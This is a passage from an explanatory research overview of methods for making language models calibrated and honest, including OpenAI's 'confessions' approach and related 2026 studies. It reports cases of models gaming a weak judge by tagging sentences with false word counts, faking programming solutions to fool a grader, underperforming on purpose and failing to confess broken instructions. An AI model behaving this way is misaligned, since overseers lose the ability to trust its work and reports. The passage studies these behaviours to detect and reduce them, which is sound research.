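A developer could avoid most of the damage from repeated passes by stopping after one, without losing accuracy. Even with the cap, calibration kept getting worse, as expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten. Without the cap, ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410.

The cap can't prevent overconfidence that comes from a mild preference. At β = 0.1, a 60% preference for firm answers raises their share from 50% to 98%, but β times the margin is only 0.41, well below even the strictest cap. The cap affects only preferences more lopsided than about 80 to 20, or pairs the model has memorised. A higher β or different preference pairs would do more to reduce overconfidence in the 60/40 case.

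### Rewarding an honest report separately

Another approach keeps the main answer's reward unchanged and trains the model to report on that answer afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version. After answering, the model is asked for a "confession" in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and reports any uncertainties. A separate judge scores the confession for honesty alone. Admitting to a shortcut doesn't reduce the reward for the answer, so the model gains nothing by hiding it.

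The judge that scores a confession doesn't need to be given the truth in advance. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that admitting a fault is usually the easiest way to satisfy the judge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Faking then has the higher expected reward. In the confession, however, the model can point to the fake, and the judge can easily confirm it. Honesty in the confession earns more reward as long as the judge accepts an admission more often than it would accept a denial.

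OpenAI tested the idea with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. When asked for sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge increasingly accepted them. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

In stress tests of a version of GPT-5 Thinking, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI defines it, this figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it then failed to confess. For example, if the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, it would have failed to confess in 11% of those.

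It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from greater honesty. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training and found that, when the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failure, where it might previously have expressed uncertainty. More thorough checking could explain this change. On a test of deliberate underperformance, the trained model often admitted to giving wrong answers but left out why. Stronger evidence of greater honesty would come from a setting where the untrained model usually lies in its confession.

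OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from confusion, such as the model not noticing its mistake. A confession can therefore reveal that a model had detected a disagreement among its sources, but not a misconception that the model represents as true. It also comes after the answer, so it helps only if someone reads it.

Because the confession and the answer come from the same parameters, training one could affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a small set of added parameters, which stay switched off while the main model answers. Training the reporter therefore can't change the answers, which protects the model's abilities but also means the answers can't become more honest.

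A later OpenAI experiment was designed to improve the answers themselves. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of training on realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, admitting uncertainty and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of honesty, deception and sycophancy, than a model given the same amount of reinforcement learning without these conversations. Training only on conversations about health also reduced deception in other subjects.

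This is the broadest transfer of any of these methods, but it doesn't show that the model's confidence became more accurate. A reward for admitting uncertainty can teach a model to hedge on every question, including ones about dates it knows. To rule that out, an evaluator would have to check whether the model hedges more on the questions it gets wrong.

### Use in commercial models

It is unclear whether frontier developers use calibration rewards in their commercial models. OpenAI presented confessions as a proof of concept, and in January 2026 Barak and colleagues still hoped to test them at a larger scale. Jagadeesh and colleagues used a realistic training setup, but their work was also an experiment. Developers' reports on their models seldom include calibration results that would let outsiders infer the answer.

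Refusal rates give only a hint, and they don't always rise from one model to the next. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the additional answers were wrong slightly more often than they were right. Under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, a model told to answer only when it is more than 50% confident should have declined those questions as a group.
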